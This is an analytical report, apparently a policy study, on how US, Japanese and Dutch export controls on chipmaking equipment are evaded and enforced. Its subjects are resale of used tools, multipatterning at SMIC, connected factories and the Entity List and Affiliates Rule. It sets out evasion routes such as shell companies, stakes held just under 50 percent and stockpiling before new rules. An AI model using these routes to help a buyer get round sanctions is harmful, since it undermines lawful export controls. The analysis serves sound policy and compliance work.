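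The buyer of a resold lithography machine also needs someone to take it apart, move it without damage, reassemble it and adjust it to the factory's process. After that the factory needs spare parts, software and repairs, often from the original maker. An AI server, by contrast, needs electricity, cooling and a network connection, and its new owner can run it without telling Nvidia. The first purchase of an advanced lithography machine is also harder to disguise, because the buyer needs a chip factory to put it in, whereas a new data centre can plausibly order thousands of AI chips.

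These obstacles are smaller for older machines. Factories sell surplus equipment when they close or upgrade a production line, and dealers refurbish it for new owners. If independent engineers can install a machine and find parts for it, its maker may never learn that it has moved.

The law on resale depends on where the machine came from. A dealer in Singapore needs a US licence to send a used American machine to SMIC. A listed Japanese machine, new or used, needs a Japanese licence to leave Japan, but Japan has much less control over it once it is lawfully in Malaysia. SMIC has little need to buy unlisted Japanese machines through a dealer abroad.

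Spare parts are easier to divert than whole machines because they are smaller, factories need them repeatedly, and a dealer can present them as stock for another customer. Banning makers from servicing their machines could increase demand for spare parts. The front-company network that CSIS's industry sources described obtained American components, but it operated inside China, not through dealers in third countries.

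Public evidence on the second-hand trade is limited. The five American prosecutions that EconoTimes reviewed all concern Nvidia equipment, and the Applied Materials case involved new machines that the manufacturer itself shipped. The evidence for Japan is weaker still, and there is no reliable public figure for how many used Japanese machines or parts reach restricted Chinese factories through third countries. The physical obstacles make large-scale resale of advanced machines unlikely, but they give much less reason to doubt resale of older tools and parts, which could move in small shipments that attract little attention.

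## Machines sold for older chips and used for advanced ones

A Chinese factory that makes 28 nm chips can openly buy most of the machines it would need to make 7 nm chips. It orders in its own name and may be telling the seller the truth about its current production. If it later uses the machines to make 7 nm chips, or moves them to a plant that makes such chips, the diversion happens inside China and involves no smuggler or foreign dealer.

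Using an American machine sold for older chips to make advanced ones may still require a US licence, but a Japanese machine that was not on a control list when it was exported generally carries no such condition.

### How older lithography machines make 7 nm chips

On a chip labelled 7 nm, the densest wiring repeats about every 40 nm, and the fins that form the transistors repeat about every 30 nm. Engineers call this repeat distance the pitch.

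An argon fluoride immersion machine shines light with a wavelength of 193 nm through a film of water. The smallest pitch it can print in one exposure is:

pitch = 2 × k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and the best immersion machines reach 1.35. The factor k₁ depends on the factory's process and cannot go below 0.25. The smallest possible pitch is therefore 2 × 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 71 nm, though in practice factories stay closer to 80 nm. This is small enough for a 28 nm chip, whose tightest wiring has a pitch of about 90 nm, but not for a 7 nm chip. Extreme ultraviolet machines can print the finer lines directly, but China cannot buy them.

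Multipatterning gets round the limit by turning each printed line into several. Tom's Hardware's *SemiAnalysis opens its own chip teardown lab* reports that SMIC has reached a pitch of 32.5 nm with quadruple patterning. In the self-aligned version of the technique, a factory could get there like this:

1. Deposition tools cover the wafer with the material that will form the circuit, then with two sacrificial layers.
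2. The immersion machine prints lines 130 nm apart, and an etching tool cuts them into the upper sacrificial layer.
3. A deposition tool coats the lines with a thin, even film that covers their tops and both sides.
4. An etching tool strips the film from the flat surfaces, then removes the original lines. Two thin walls now stand where each line was, so the pitch is 65 nm.
5. An etching tool copies the walls into the lower sacrificial layer, and the factory repeats steps 3 and 4. The pitch is now 32.5 nm.
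6. The immersion machine prints the places where the lines should break, and a final etch cuts the finished pattern into the circuit material.

The immersion machine is used only in steps 2 and 6. Deposition and etching tools perform the other steps, so a country that wants to prevent multipatterning has to consider those tools as well as lithography. CSIS reports that many of the tools the United States added to its controls in December 2024 are there specifically to make multipatterning harder. US officials expected the change to have the most effect once allies adopted it.

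Every extra step takes time and can spoil the wafer. SMIC once expected to produce hundreds of thousands of 7 nm wafers a month, but in late 2024 it was still making only tens of thousands, at the low end of that range. But the technique works. According to CSIS, SMIC was selling 7 nm chips by July 2022 and a year later made the 7 nm processor in a new Huawei phone. In 2026 the chip research company SemiAnalysis took apart a later Huawei phone chip and judged SMIC's newest process comparable to TSMC's N6, an improved version of TSMC's 7 nm process.

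SMIC's first 7 nm chips came out before the October 2022 controls. They are evidence that older lithography machines can make chips this advanced, but not that anyone diverted a machine.

### Why a technical threshold cannot settle the question

US rules restrict the best immersion machines for every buyer in China, and lesser ones only for advanced-node plants and certain listed companies. The rules separate the two groups by overlay, the error in placing one pattern on top of another. The stricter group covers machines with an overlay of 1.5 nm or less, which includes ASML's NXT:2000i and later models. The older NXT:1980i just misses that threshold. Overlay is a sensible criterion because the cuts in multipatterning have to land on very narrow lines. But a machine with slightly worse overlay can still make 7 nm chips, though more of them will be defective.

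Chinese buyers responded by shifting to the older NXT:1980i. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that their orders for it nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the newer NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero. The older machine can make 7 nm chips, though less efficiently, but it is also a normal choice for a 28 nm factory, so the orders alone don't show what the buyers intended. Since September 2024, less advanced immersion machines, including the NXT:1980i, have also needed a Dutch licence. A year later, the committee still described the NXT:1980i as barred only to particular factories, so Dutch officials were presumably approving sales to others.

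A government could lower the threshold to cover the NXT:1980i for every buyer, but the rule would then also cover sales to genuine 28 nm factories. Precise thresholds also give manufacturers a reason to design a capable machine that falls just outside them.

Thresholds for chips have a similar weakness. According to the SemiAnalysis report *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), the 2022 controls covered the Chinese memory maker CXMT because of the spacing of features on its chips. In 2023 the United States changed how it calculated that spacing, which put CXMT just outside the controls even though its process was the same. CXMT also renamed the process "19nm", a label above the 18 nm limit.

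The US end-use rule restricts machines based on the factory that will use them rather than on thresholds for the machines themselves. CSIS calls it the strictest part of the October 2022 package, but not necessarily the most effective. Applying it requires knowing what a factory makes and where one factory ends and the next begins.

### SMIC's connected factories

Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC factories joined by a "wafer bridge", whose automated overhead track can carry wafers between them. They say the factory that makes advanced chips is on the Entity List, while its neighbour runs older processes and can freely import dual-purpose tools. With such a track, a wafer can leave the advanced line, go next door for one etching step and come back, without anyone having to move a machine.

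Patel and colleagues infer that 7 nm wafers cross the bridge, but confirming this would take production records or a witness. The bridge shows only that wafers could cross, and chipmakers have ordinary reasons to connect their buildings, such as using spare capacity. Still, a rule that treats the two buildings as separate factories relies on SMIC to keep them separate, even though it has a strong incentive not to.

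In the same report they point to unlisted factories next to listed ones. Pengjin High-Tech, which they place in Huawei's factory network, was building across the street from PXW, a listed maker of advanced chips. This is weaker evidence than the bridge, because satellite photographs of neighbouring buildings show only that sharing would be convenient. They also describe a simpler method, which BIS can act against only if it finds out. The buyer has a tool delivered to a warehouse and later installs it in whichever plant needs it.

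SMIC also obtained American equipment with BIS's approval. When BIS listed the company in 2020, it applied a presumption of denial only to equipment "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nm and below, and reviewed everything else case by case. The Select Committee obtained licensing data from two toolmakers for roughly 2021 to 2024:

| | Applications for SMIC and its affiliates | Approved | Denied | Returned without action | Pending |
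|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First toolmaker | 196 | 110 | 22 | 32 | 32 |
| Second toolmaker | 66 | 39 | 5 | 13 | 9 |

The data did not include what the items were. The committee thought they were very unlikely to be advanced equipment, but a dual-purpose tool can be useful at 7 nm even if it doesn't look advanced.

SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars*, written after the 2023 rule changes, put SMIC's 7 nm capacity at nearly 20,000 wafers a month, enough for millions of AI chips a year even if half were defective. China has produced far fewer AI chips than that, partly because it lacks high-bandwidth memory. The Select Committee cites a US government assessment that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025, and another analysis that put the figure at 800,000. There is no public estimate of how much of this output depended on diverted machines rather than machines SMIC bought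 before the rules or received under licence.

### What toolmakers know about their machines

In a passage quoted by CSIS, SemiAnalysis alleges that toolmakers sell SMIC nearly everything they offer for "28nm" production, because most of the same tools also work at 7 nm. It says that "SMIC is lying to the firms' faces and using them for 7nm," and that people at the toolmakers may know this and be ignoring it.

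SemiAnalysis accepts that SMIC was expanding its 28 nm production, though by much less than SMIC said, so any single order could be genuine. Only the combined orders would look wrong, because a 7 nm line needs far more etching and deposition for each lithography machine than a 28 nm line. Each toolmaker, however, sees only its own part of the order. CSIS thinks the US government gave the allegation some credence, because the government added new red flags for such sales in December 2024.

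The five largest toolmakers (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States, ASML and Tokyo Electron) each told the Select Committee that they complied with export controls or had adequate procedures for doing so. The committee did not investigate these claims or accuse any of the companies of breaking the law. The claims and the allegation could both be true, because under a rule based on the seller's knowledge, a company can comply fully while its machines are used to make 7 nm chips.

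A seller's claim not to know that its machines are used for advanced chips is harder to believe if its engineers visit the factory regularly, as the host notes in ChinaTalk's *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls*. Patel and colleagues write that advanced machines also send operating data to their makers' support staff, but that Chinese law stops American companies from passing the data to foreign parties. An engineer who maintains an etcher in the older of two connected buildings may still see nothing unusual, because the etcher is where it should be.

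### Buying before the rules take effect

In June and July 2023 China imported about 72 percent more chipmaking equipment than a year earlier, as buyers stocked up on Japanese and Dutch machines that would soon need a licence.

In November 2024 CSIS concluded that fear of future controls was the most likely reason for the toolmakers' fast-growing sales in China. Toolmakers' executives supported this. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and another Dutch toolmaker, ASM, told investors that Chinese chipmakers would probably soon buy less because they were struggling to "digest" what they had already bought. The next month a Lam Research executive described "inventory stocking". CSIS inferred that many machines had not yet been installed.

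Stockpiling makes end-use control harder. Inspectors can't check how a machine is used while it is in storage, and its owner can decide how to use it years after the seller asked about its intended use. A later rule can stop further sales, but it doesn't recover machines already delivered.

### How much the toolmakers sold

In 2024, China accounted for 44 percent of revenue at Tokyo Electron and 36 percent at both ASML and Applied Materials, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025).

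The Select Committee found that the five toolmakers earned $38 billion in China in 2024, 39 percent of their worldwide revenue. State-owned companies accounted for 69 percent of the revenue from China. China makes up a larger share of the machines ASML sells than of its revenue, because the extreme ultraviolet machines it sells elsewhere cost far more.

| China's share of ASML's lithography machines, by number sold | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
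|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry deep ultraviolet | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography | 29% | 44% | 59% |

The committee also compared sales to Chinese companies that were already on a US restricted list when they bought. In 2024 the three American toolmakers together sold these companies $786 million of equipment, 56 percent less than in 2022. Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion that year and ASML $2.98 billion, and the two firms' combined sales to such companies had more than tripled since 2022. Tokyo Electron's sales are better evidence of the gap between American and allied rules, because the company competes directly with American firms. ASML has no American rival in lithography, so its growth did not come at American firms' expense.

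The committee mentions, without giving details, that Japan and the Netherlands have restricted some Tokyo Electron and ASML tools by end user. These may be unpublished controls of the kind CSIS did not rule out, but if so, they still allowed billions of dollars of sales.

### Sales in 2025 and 2026

China's total spending on chipmaking equipment was $49.3 billion in 2025, 0.5 percent less than in 2024, according to SEMI (2026). In the first quarter of 2026 it was $10.99 billion, up 7 percent from a year earlier, according to TelecomLead's *Global Semiconductor Equipment Market Reaches Record $36.55 bn in Q1 2026*.

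But *China's chip-equipment push starts to weigh on Japanese suppliers* (Wang, 2026) reports that five large Japanese suppliers sold 12 percent less to China in the year to March 2026. *历史首次，日本五大芯片制造设备制造商对华销售额下降10%* (齐, 2026), a Chinese account of Nikkei Asia's reporting, calls this the first fall on record. China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales dropped from 50 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to 27 percent in early 2026, and its share of ASML's sales fell to 19 percent.

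China's share of Lam Research's revenue has been less steady. It was 35 percent in the quarter to 27 September 2026, up from 26 percent in the previous quarter but down from 43 percent a year earlier. Lam told investors that US licensing rules had already reduced its revenue from China, according to EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026).

The fall in Japanese sales should not be credited mainly to Japan's list. Chinese toolmakers supplied 21 percent, by value, of the machines for making circuits on wafers that China bought in 2025, up from 10 percent in 2021, according to figures that 齐 takes from the Japanese research company MIR. *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026) reports a Chinese research company's count, which puts Chinese-made equipment at about 23 percent of purchases and 35 percent of installations. China's share of a toolmaker's revenue can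 also shrink because other customers are buying more, and equipment spending in Taiwan rose 90 percent in 2025.

### Servicing and spare parts

Chipmaking machines need constant attention, so ASML and Tokyo Electron station staff at customers' factories to do preventive maintenance, recalibrate machines and replace parts, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. For example, the laser that produces an immersion machine's light eventually wears out, and the replacement usually comes from a specialist such as Cymer, which ASML owns, or Gigaphoton of Japan. If a government controls only new machines, manufacturers can still keep installed ones running.

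American companies may not service machines in China's advanced-node plants without a licence. ChinaTalk reports that Japan and the Netherlands let their companies service machines in those plants, even machines the companies can no longer sell there. The Dutch government reportedly refused to renew ASML's servicing licence, but the servicing evidently continued. McGuire (2025) told a US House committee that servicing and components from allied countries help advanced Chinese factories maintain their machines. The MATCH Act would push allies to stop this support.

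ASML has a repair centre in Beijing. In 2023 and 2024 it applied for US licences to supply its Chinese repair subsidiaries and two chipmakers, SwaySure and SiEn, which the Select Committee links to Huawei. BIS had approved none of the applications that the committee saw. However, ASML generally does not need US approval for what it ships from the Netherlands.

Some experts told ChinaTalk that the machines could be inoperable within a year if allied support stopped. Patel and colleagues thought that cutting off both equipment and servicing would leave existing factories severely handicapped, and perhaps inoperable, within six months.

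ChinaTalk itself is more doubtful about a rapid shutdown. Most of the engineers who service these machines in China are Chinese, hired locally or through subcontractors, and the factories could employ them directly if ASML and Tokyo Electron left. Parts would be harder to replace, though a Chinese company, RSLaser, might supply light sources, and unauthorised suppliers already sell copies of other parts. ChinaTalk concedes that nobody knows how well these substitutes would work. The prediction of a rapid shutdown seems overstated for etching and deposition tools but more plausible for lithography, where Chinese firms have much less to offer.

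Withdrawing the engineers would also have a cost for enforcement, since they are among the few outsiders who see what a machine is doing.

### Components for Chinese toolmakers

Patel and colleagues report that factories often install a Chinese tool beside its foreign equivalent and run the same experiments on both, so that the Chinese toolmaker can use the foreign machine's readings to improve its own machine. A foreign machine can therefore help Chinese toolmakers catch up even if it never processes an advanced chip.

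These toolmakers also buy foreign components. Toolmakers in general often buy half or more of their components from other companies, according to the Select Committee, and ASML has told investors that it would effectively have to stop business if it lost Carl Zeiss, its optics supplier. The United States restricts parts for many Chinese toolmakers by putting the companies on the Entity List, but Japan and the Netherlands have not done the same. In 2024 Patel and colleagues found it absurd that China could not buy an extreme ultraviolet machine while the machine's optics were unrestricted. They proposed controlling fewer than 100 critical components, including projection optics, the stages that hold photomasks, and the generators that power plasma etchers.

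Such a control may come late for etching and deposition tools. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese tools of both kinds are at or near the level needed for advanced chips, though they are slower and China could not quickly build enough of them. China had not produced a commercially viable immersion lithography machine by October 2025, when the Select Committee reported that SMIC was testing a prototype.

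## Naming buyers and their subsidiaries

When BIS puts a Chinese toolmaker on the Entity List, an American supplier may need a licence to sell it even components that are not on any goods list. Officials do not have to work out which machine a component will go into. But the restriction applies by name, and the toolmaker may own companies with other names.

### How a company gets onto the Entity List

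The Entity List began in February 1997 as a measure against the spread of nuclear weapons. Later amendments widened it to cover threats to American national security and foreign policy interests. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), the text of the Affiliates Rule, gives the current test for listing an organisation. Officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it has acted against those interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. They do not have to show that it broke any law.

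A committee from the Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides which companies to list. A majority can add a company, but removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote. Each entry states which items need a licence and how officials will judge applications. A listed company also loses most of the usual licence exceptions. The licence requirement applies whether the company is the purchaser, an intermediary, the recipient or the final user.

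An exporter therefore has to screen everyone involved in a sale, usually by searching the government's Consolidated Screening List, which combines several lists of restricted parties. Liability is strict, so a seller that supplies a listed company without a licence has violated the rules even if it did not know who the customer was. BIS does consider the seller's knowledge when setting a penalty. The end-use rule for chip plants, by contrast, depends on what the seller knows.

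Since 2024 BIS has also listed some addresses without naming a company, according to Kharon, a firm that sells compliance data. The restriction applies to a new shell company at such an address without a separate entry, but the company can avoid it by moving.

### The 140 additions of December 2024

BIS's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) named 136 organisations in China, two in South Korea and one each in Japan and Singapore. The grounds for listing them varied, although the package is usually described as a measure against diversion.

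| Organisations | Number | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly toolmakers, their suppliers and subsidiaries | 110 | Helping to develop or make chips for military use |
| Companies connected with Huawei's plans, including SwaySure and SiEn | 10 | Risk of helping Huawei to develop Chinese production of advanced-node chips |
| Dongfang Jingyuan and related companies | 7 | Developing lithography technology with advanced plants that make military chips |
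| AccoTest, Huafeng and related test equipment companies | 4 | Risk of diverting American goods to listed companies |
| Two investment firms and the technology company Wingtech | 3 | Helping China's government to acquire foreign chip companies and move them to China |
| Research institutions | 3 | Work on advanced-node chips and chips for military use |
| An SMIC research company and a Beijing innovation centre | 2 | Acquiring, or trying to acquire, American tools that could support advanced production at listed companies |
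| XMC | 1 | Risk of becoming involved in advanced-node production |

Exporters need a licence to send any item under US jurisdiction to any of the 140 entities, and applications for nearly all of them face a presumption of denial. BIS also tightened SMIC's main entry, which since 2020 had allowed case-by-case review for most equipment. Officials now presume denial for everything except items used to process 200 mm wafers at plants built for that smaller size, which is common in older production.

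BIS expected the additions to produce 200 more licence applications a year, fewer than two per organisation. Few sellers are likely to apply for a licence that they expect officials to refuse.

### What a listing adds to a goods list

CSIS asked why the additions were necessary, since the end-use rule should already have covered most of what these organisations were doing. One reason is that a listing removes doubt about a customer that BIS had previously allowed companies to supply. Another is that Japan and the Netherlands, which have fewer licensing staff, can use the American names as a guide when assessing their own applications. The listings also cover components for Chinese toolmakers, which allied rules mostly do not restrict.

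Listing a company works less well if suppliers in other countries keep selling to it. After 2022, American toolmakers sold less to restricted Chinese companies, but Tokyo Electron and ASML sold more to them.

Foreign suppliers can also influence who gets listed. The December 2024 additions omitted CXMT, the memory chipmaker that a change in a technical formula had already put outside the 2023 controls. CSIS considered it one of only two Chinese companies with a credible path to making advanced high-bandwidth memory. It was also a very large customer, having expanded from 70,000 wafers a month in 2022 to 200,000 in 2024. An unconfirmed DigiTimes report said the Japanese government had argued forcefully against listing it.

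*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a committee of US departments later approved CXMT, the AI company DeepSeek and more than 100 others for listing, but the administration held off to avoid friction with China. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, covering the same Reuters story in *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), dates the approval to 2025. Once the Reuters story was out, these companies had strong reason to stockpile. Huawei had built up a multiyear supply of important American chips before the United States tightened Huawei's listing in 2020.

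### Subsidiaries that BIS has not listed

Before the Affiliates Rule, BIS applied a listing to the named company and to any branch in the same country that was not legally distinct from it. A subsidiary with its own legal identity could buy unless BIS listed it too. A listed Chinese company's sales office in Malaysia was also not covered unless BIS listed it separately or the seller had information that the goods were for the Chinese company. This standard applies again while the Affiliates Rule is suspended.

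The standard helps explain why the December 2024 list is so long. Nine entries carry the name of Naura, one of China's largest toolmakers, and eleven carry that of Skyverse, another toolmaker. If either group registers a new subsidiary, BIS has to publish another rule to cover it.

An unlisted subsidiary can buy for itself, but if it acts as an agent, front or shell company for its listed parent, the sale would probably break the rules, according to BIS guidance quoted by Kharon. BIS also encourages sellers to make extra checks when they know a customer belongs to a listed group. But the paperwork may be identical whether a machine is for the subsidiary's own factory or for its parent.

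### How the Affiliates Rule counts owners

The Affiliates Rule borrows its threshold from Treasury sanctions. It restricts any foreign company in which restricted owners together hold at least 50 percent:

stake of restricted owner 1 + stake of restricted owner 2 + … ≥ 50%

An owner counts as restricted if it is on a covered list or if it is restricted because of its own owners. The rule covers the Entity List, the Military End-User List (which requires licences for a narrower set of goods) and certain parties under Treasury sanctions.

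BIS gives an example with two listed companies, A and B. A owns 35 percent of company C and B owns 15 percent. Together they own 50 percent, so C is restricted. C owns 50 percent of company D. Because C is restricted, its whole stake counts, and D is restricted too.

A and B's combined economic interest in D is only 25 percent (50% × 50%). The rule determines whether each company in the chain is restricted, then restarts the calculation at the next level, rather than multiplying stakes in this way.

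If A owns 34 percent of C instead of 35, A and B together own 49 percent, so C is not restricted. C's stake in D then does not count, and D is not restricted even if C owns all of it. In that case A and B have a 49 percent economic interest in D, almost twice as much as in the example that the rule covers.

If a friendly investor owned the remaining 51 percent of C and let A choose the directors and run the factory, C would still fall below the threshold, because the rule is based on ownership, not control. Restrictions also do not pass upwards from a listed company to its unlisted parent, so a sister company under that parent may still be free to buy. The rule does not cover companies in the United States, whoever owns them.

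If a company's owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply to the company. Suppose A and B are both owners of C. A needs a licence for everything and faces a presumption of denial, while B needs one only for goods on the Commerce Control List and gets case-by-case review. C is treated like A, even if A owns 15 percent and B owns 35.

This can let a small shareholder determine which restrictions apply to a company. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb describes a company that is 45 percent owned by a firm on the Military End-User List and 10 percent owned by one on the Entity List. The restrictions on the 10 percent owner apply to the whole company. If that owner is one of the Huawei companies under special rules for foreign-made goods, the customer may also need a licence for some of those goods.

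### Unclear ownership and minority stakes

The rule adds a red flag for cases where an exporter knows that a listed company owns part of a customer but cannot find out how much. The exporter must then establish the percentage or obtain a licence before shipping, unless an exception applies. The licence application must name the listed owners, describe the exporter's search and explain why it failed. If BIS finds that the listed owners hold less than 50 percent in total, it returns the application and says that no licence is necessary.

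A significant minority stake or another close tie, such as shared board members, is also a red flag. In the 49 percent example, the seller would have to look into the risk that A or B would receive the goods. It could still ship without a licence if it resolved that concern and no other control applied. BIS can list a company individually at any level of ownership.

These duties depend on what the exporter knows. If a listed company has completely hidden its stake in a buyer, the exporter may take the buyer for an ordinary customer and ship. Strict liability gives the exporter a reason to search harder, but it doesn't open secret ownership records or correct false ones.

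The rule would have helped in some of the earlier cases but not others. Assuming YMTC held at least half of XMC, the rule would have restricted XMC as soon as YMTC was listed, two years before BIS listed XMC itself. It would not have stopped Sophgo's orders to TSMC, because there is no public evidence that Huawei owned Sophgo. It might also have missed the ten companies that BIS listed in 2024 for what they might do for Huawei, since BIS did not say that Huawei owned them.

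A listed company can also set up a new shell company in an employee's name. This is riskier than registering a subsidiary because the employee legally owns whatever the shell buys, which may include machines worth millions of dollars, and because the scheme depends on lying to sellers. The rule would therefore remove the easiest lawful way to use shell companies and spare BIS from listing every new subsidiary, but it would not end their use.

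### The cost of tracing owners

BIS estimated that the rule would lead to 245 more licence applications and 35 more appeals a year. At its standard estimates of 29.4 minutes per application and 15 hours per appeal, that comes to about 645 hours of paperwork a year for all exporters. The figure leaves out most of the work, which is tracing customers' owners to find out whether an application is necessary.

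BIS argued that exporters should already be checking who owns their customers to comply with Treasury sanctions, and can buy ownership data from commercial providers. It conceded that these searches could take longer than checking names, especially for privately held companies. The Consolidated Screening List would also no longer show every restricted company. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% ‘Affiliates’ Rule Across Entity List*, a law firm's summary, called the new duty to investigate customers "eye-popping".

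The burden of checking ownership depends on what a company sells. SMIC paid Applied Materials an average of nearly $8 million per machine between 2016 and 2020, and a toolmaker can afford to investigate such a customer thoroughly. A distributor that sells inexpensive valves to thousands of factories cannot investigate each one as thoroughly. Parts are also easier to divert than machines, so ownership checks are likely to be least thorough in a trade that badly needs them.

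### Suspension and retaliation

The rule took effect on 29 September 2025 and lasted six weeks. Throughout, a temporary licence allowed sales to restricted affiliates in certain allied countries and to some joint ventures with American or allied companies, as Egan, Fisch and colleagues explain in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*. With such broad exemptions, six weeks is too short to show whether the rule reduces diversion.

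On 30 October, after trade talks with China, the United States announced a one-year pause of the rule. In return, China agreed to suspend broad new export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. BIS suspended the whole rule from 10 November, so subsidiaries of listed companies outside China also benefited.

Days before the one-year suspension was due to end, BIS extended it to 10 January 2027, when the rule will return unless BIS acts again. BIS has not yet responded to the public comments it invited, including on whether the threshold should be lower than 50 percent. China extended its own suspension of controls on 16 American organisations by two months from the same date, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

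China had also retaliated against individual listings. It responded to the December 2024 additions with new restrictions on dual-use exports to the United States, according to WorldECR's *China hits back as US adds 140 companies to Entity List* (2024). A measure from that year blocked, in principle, exports of dual-use items related to gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials. It is suspended until 27 January 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

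In June 2026 China barred exports of dual-use goods to ten American organisations, including the rare earth companies MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026) reported that this was a response to the United States adding Chinese firms to its list of companies linked to China's military. That list is separate from the Entity List and milder, so a government cannot count on avoiding retaliation by choosing a milder list.

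Retaliation is the most serious objection because it has already changed American policy. The United States traded away the Affiliates Rule, at least temporarily, and reportedly held back more than 100 approved listings. A smaller ally would have less to bargain with. But the objection applies to other controls too, since China warned the Dutch government about a goods list that named no country.

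### What an allied list would need

An allied list of chip buyers would need grounds beyond weapons of mass destruction and the conventional weapons that Japan has added. Allies could list companies for making advanced-node chips, or for buying equipment on behalf of a company that makes them. The American list was once as narrow as the existing allied lists, and its December 2024 entries include wording on the risk of diversion that allies could use.

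A list of buyers would also have to require licences for unlisted items. Japanese and Dutch officials can already refuse a listed machine because of who ordered it, so a list of buyers that covered only those machines would add little. The gap is in dual-purpose tools, components and spare parts that companies can export without applying for a licence.

Exporters must be able to apply any rule on subsidiaries. An ownership threshold below 50 percent would catch more of the structures designed to evade the controls, but it would also restrict more joint ventures in which a company on the end-user list has little influence. A test of control would fit the purpose better, but a seller may be unable to tell who directs a customer's purchases.

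According to Morrison Foerster, the American rule of November 2026 on AI chips uses a different test, based on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A Chinese factory 49 percent owned by parties on an end-user list would meet this test without anyone adding up ownership shares, but so would every harmless Chinese company. The test therefore suits a country-wide rule better than a list of selected buyers.

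Allies would also need to list the same companies. If only Japan restricted SwaySure, the company could look for a Dutch or South Korean supplier instead. Entries would need Chinese-language names, aliases and addresses, because one company can appear under several names. XMC, for example, is on the American list as Wuhan Xinxin Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited.

To keep a common end-user list, allies would have to share evidence, some of it probably classified, and agree on what it proves. If every ally has to consent, the list may shrink to companies that none of them wants to supply. Japan's reported objection to listing CXMT suggests that allies would find it hardest to agree on the largest customers. They could avoid that problem by agreeing on a core list and letting each country add names, but buyers could then exploit some differences between the national lists.

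Updates would have to be more frequent than the roughly annual American revisions, and take effect quickly. Most of the December 2024 listings applied on the day BIS announced them, so buyers had no time to stockpile, whereas the Japanese and Dutch goods lists of 2023 gave them a notice period. Governments can also notify sellers individually while they prepare a public entry, as BIS did with SMIC almost three months before listing it.

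### Japan's route and the EU's

Japan could probably build such a list under its existing law, judging by its Ukraine-related export bans on Chinese organisations. METI already has a process for adding names to its End User List.

METI would still have to add chipmaking as a ground and attach a firm licence requirement to it. The harder legal question is whether supplying a commercial chipmaker with no known military customers threatens "international peace and security", the ground that Japanese law requires. Japan accepted a broad reading of that phrase when it restricted chipmaking equipment in 2023, but that restriction applied to machines, so Japan did not have to accuse any particular company.

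Naming buyers is harder for EU governments, because they can restrict a named company only through sanctions, which need unanimity. A single government worried about Chinese investment or retaliation could block a listing. Adding new subsidiaries later would also need unanimity, so the list would be difficult to keep up to date. An ownership rule would matter more in the EU than in the United States, because each listing is much harder to obtain.

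The Netherlands could restrict particular buyers to some extent without the rest of the EU. It can add machines to its national goods list, then refuse licences for some buyers while approving the same machine for others. This is practical for ASML, which sells a small range of expensive and easily identified machines. It would be much less practical for components, because the Dutch government would have to describe each type of part on the list before it could refuse a licence to export it to a Chinese toolmaker.

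## Restricting sales to a whole country

A Chinese chipmaker can register new companies faster than a government can add them to a list. A country-wide rule avoids this problem by covering every buyer in the country, including those officials have never heard of. On 7 October 2022 the United States introduced such a rule for the most powerful AI chips and some machines that make advanced chips.

### Why the United States stopped sorting military from civilian buyers

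The older policy had barred chip sales to the Chinese military but not to Chinese companies, so military units could buy chips from those companies. BIS explained the change in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), arguing that China's policy of military-civil fusion "deliberately blurs the lines" between business and military programmes, and that the Chinese government can demand information and help from companies. If any company might have to help the military, checking that a customer is civilian does little to keep chips from military use.

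Suppose a hospital group in Shanghai orders 500 restricted chips. Under the older policy, the seller had to consider whether the group was buying for the military. Since October 2022, the chips have needed a licence even if the hospitals will only use them to read scans. The seller has to know what the chips are and which country they are going to, but the customer's identity matters only if the seller applies for a licence.

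Most chipmaking machines are dual-purpose tools, which BIS left under the end-use rule, so sellers still have to find out what a factory makes. One commenter warned BIS that Chinese chipmakers might resell machines, or whole production lines, to companies that make military products. BIS replied that such transfers already need authorisation and that toolmakers usually have staff on site, but these safeguards depend on someone noticing what happens inside the factory.

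Many commenters objected to the breadth of the rule, while BIS called it a "scalpel approach". Whether the rule is too broad depends on its purpose. If the aim is to stop military use, it also restricts many buyers with no military role. CSIS describes a wider aim, choking off China's access to the future of AI. Under that aim, a commercial AI company is itself a target, and there is no reason to separate civilian customers from military ones.

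### Thresholds, headquarters and presumption of denial

BIS has extended the original rule several times, mostly in response to ways around it.

| Date | What BIS added | Way around the earlier rule |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | The same licence requirements for Macau | Shipping goods through Macau |
| November 2023 | New chip thresholds; companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate | Chips designed to fit under the old thresholds; purchases by foreign subsidiaries |
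| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory | Making AI chips in China with imported memory |
| November 2026 | Large-scale remote use by Chinese companies; AI chips for five more countries | Renting chips abroad; resale through third countries |

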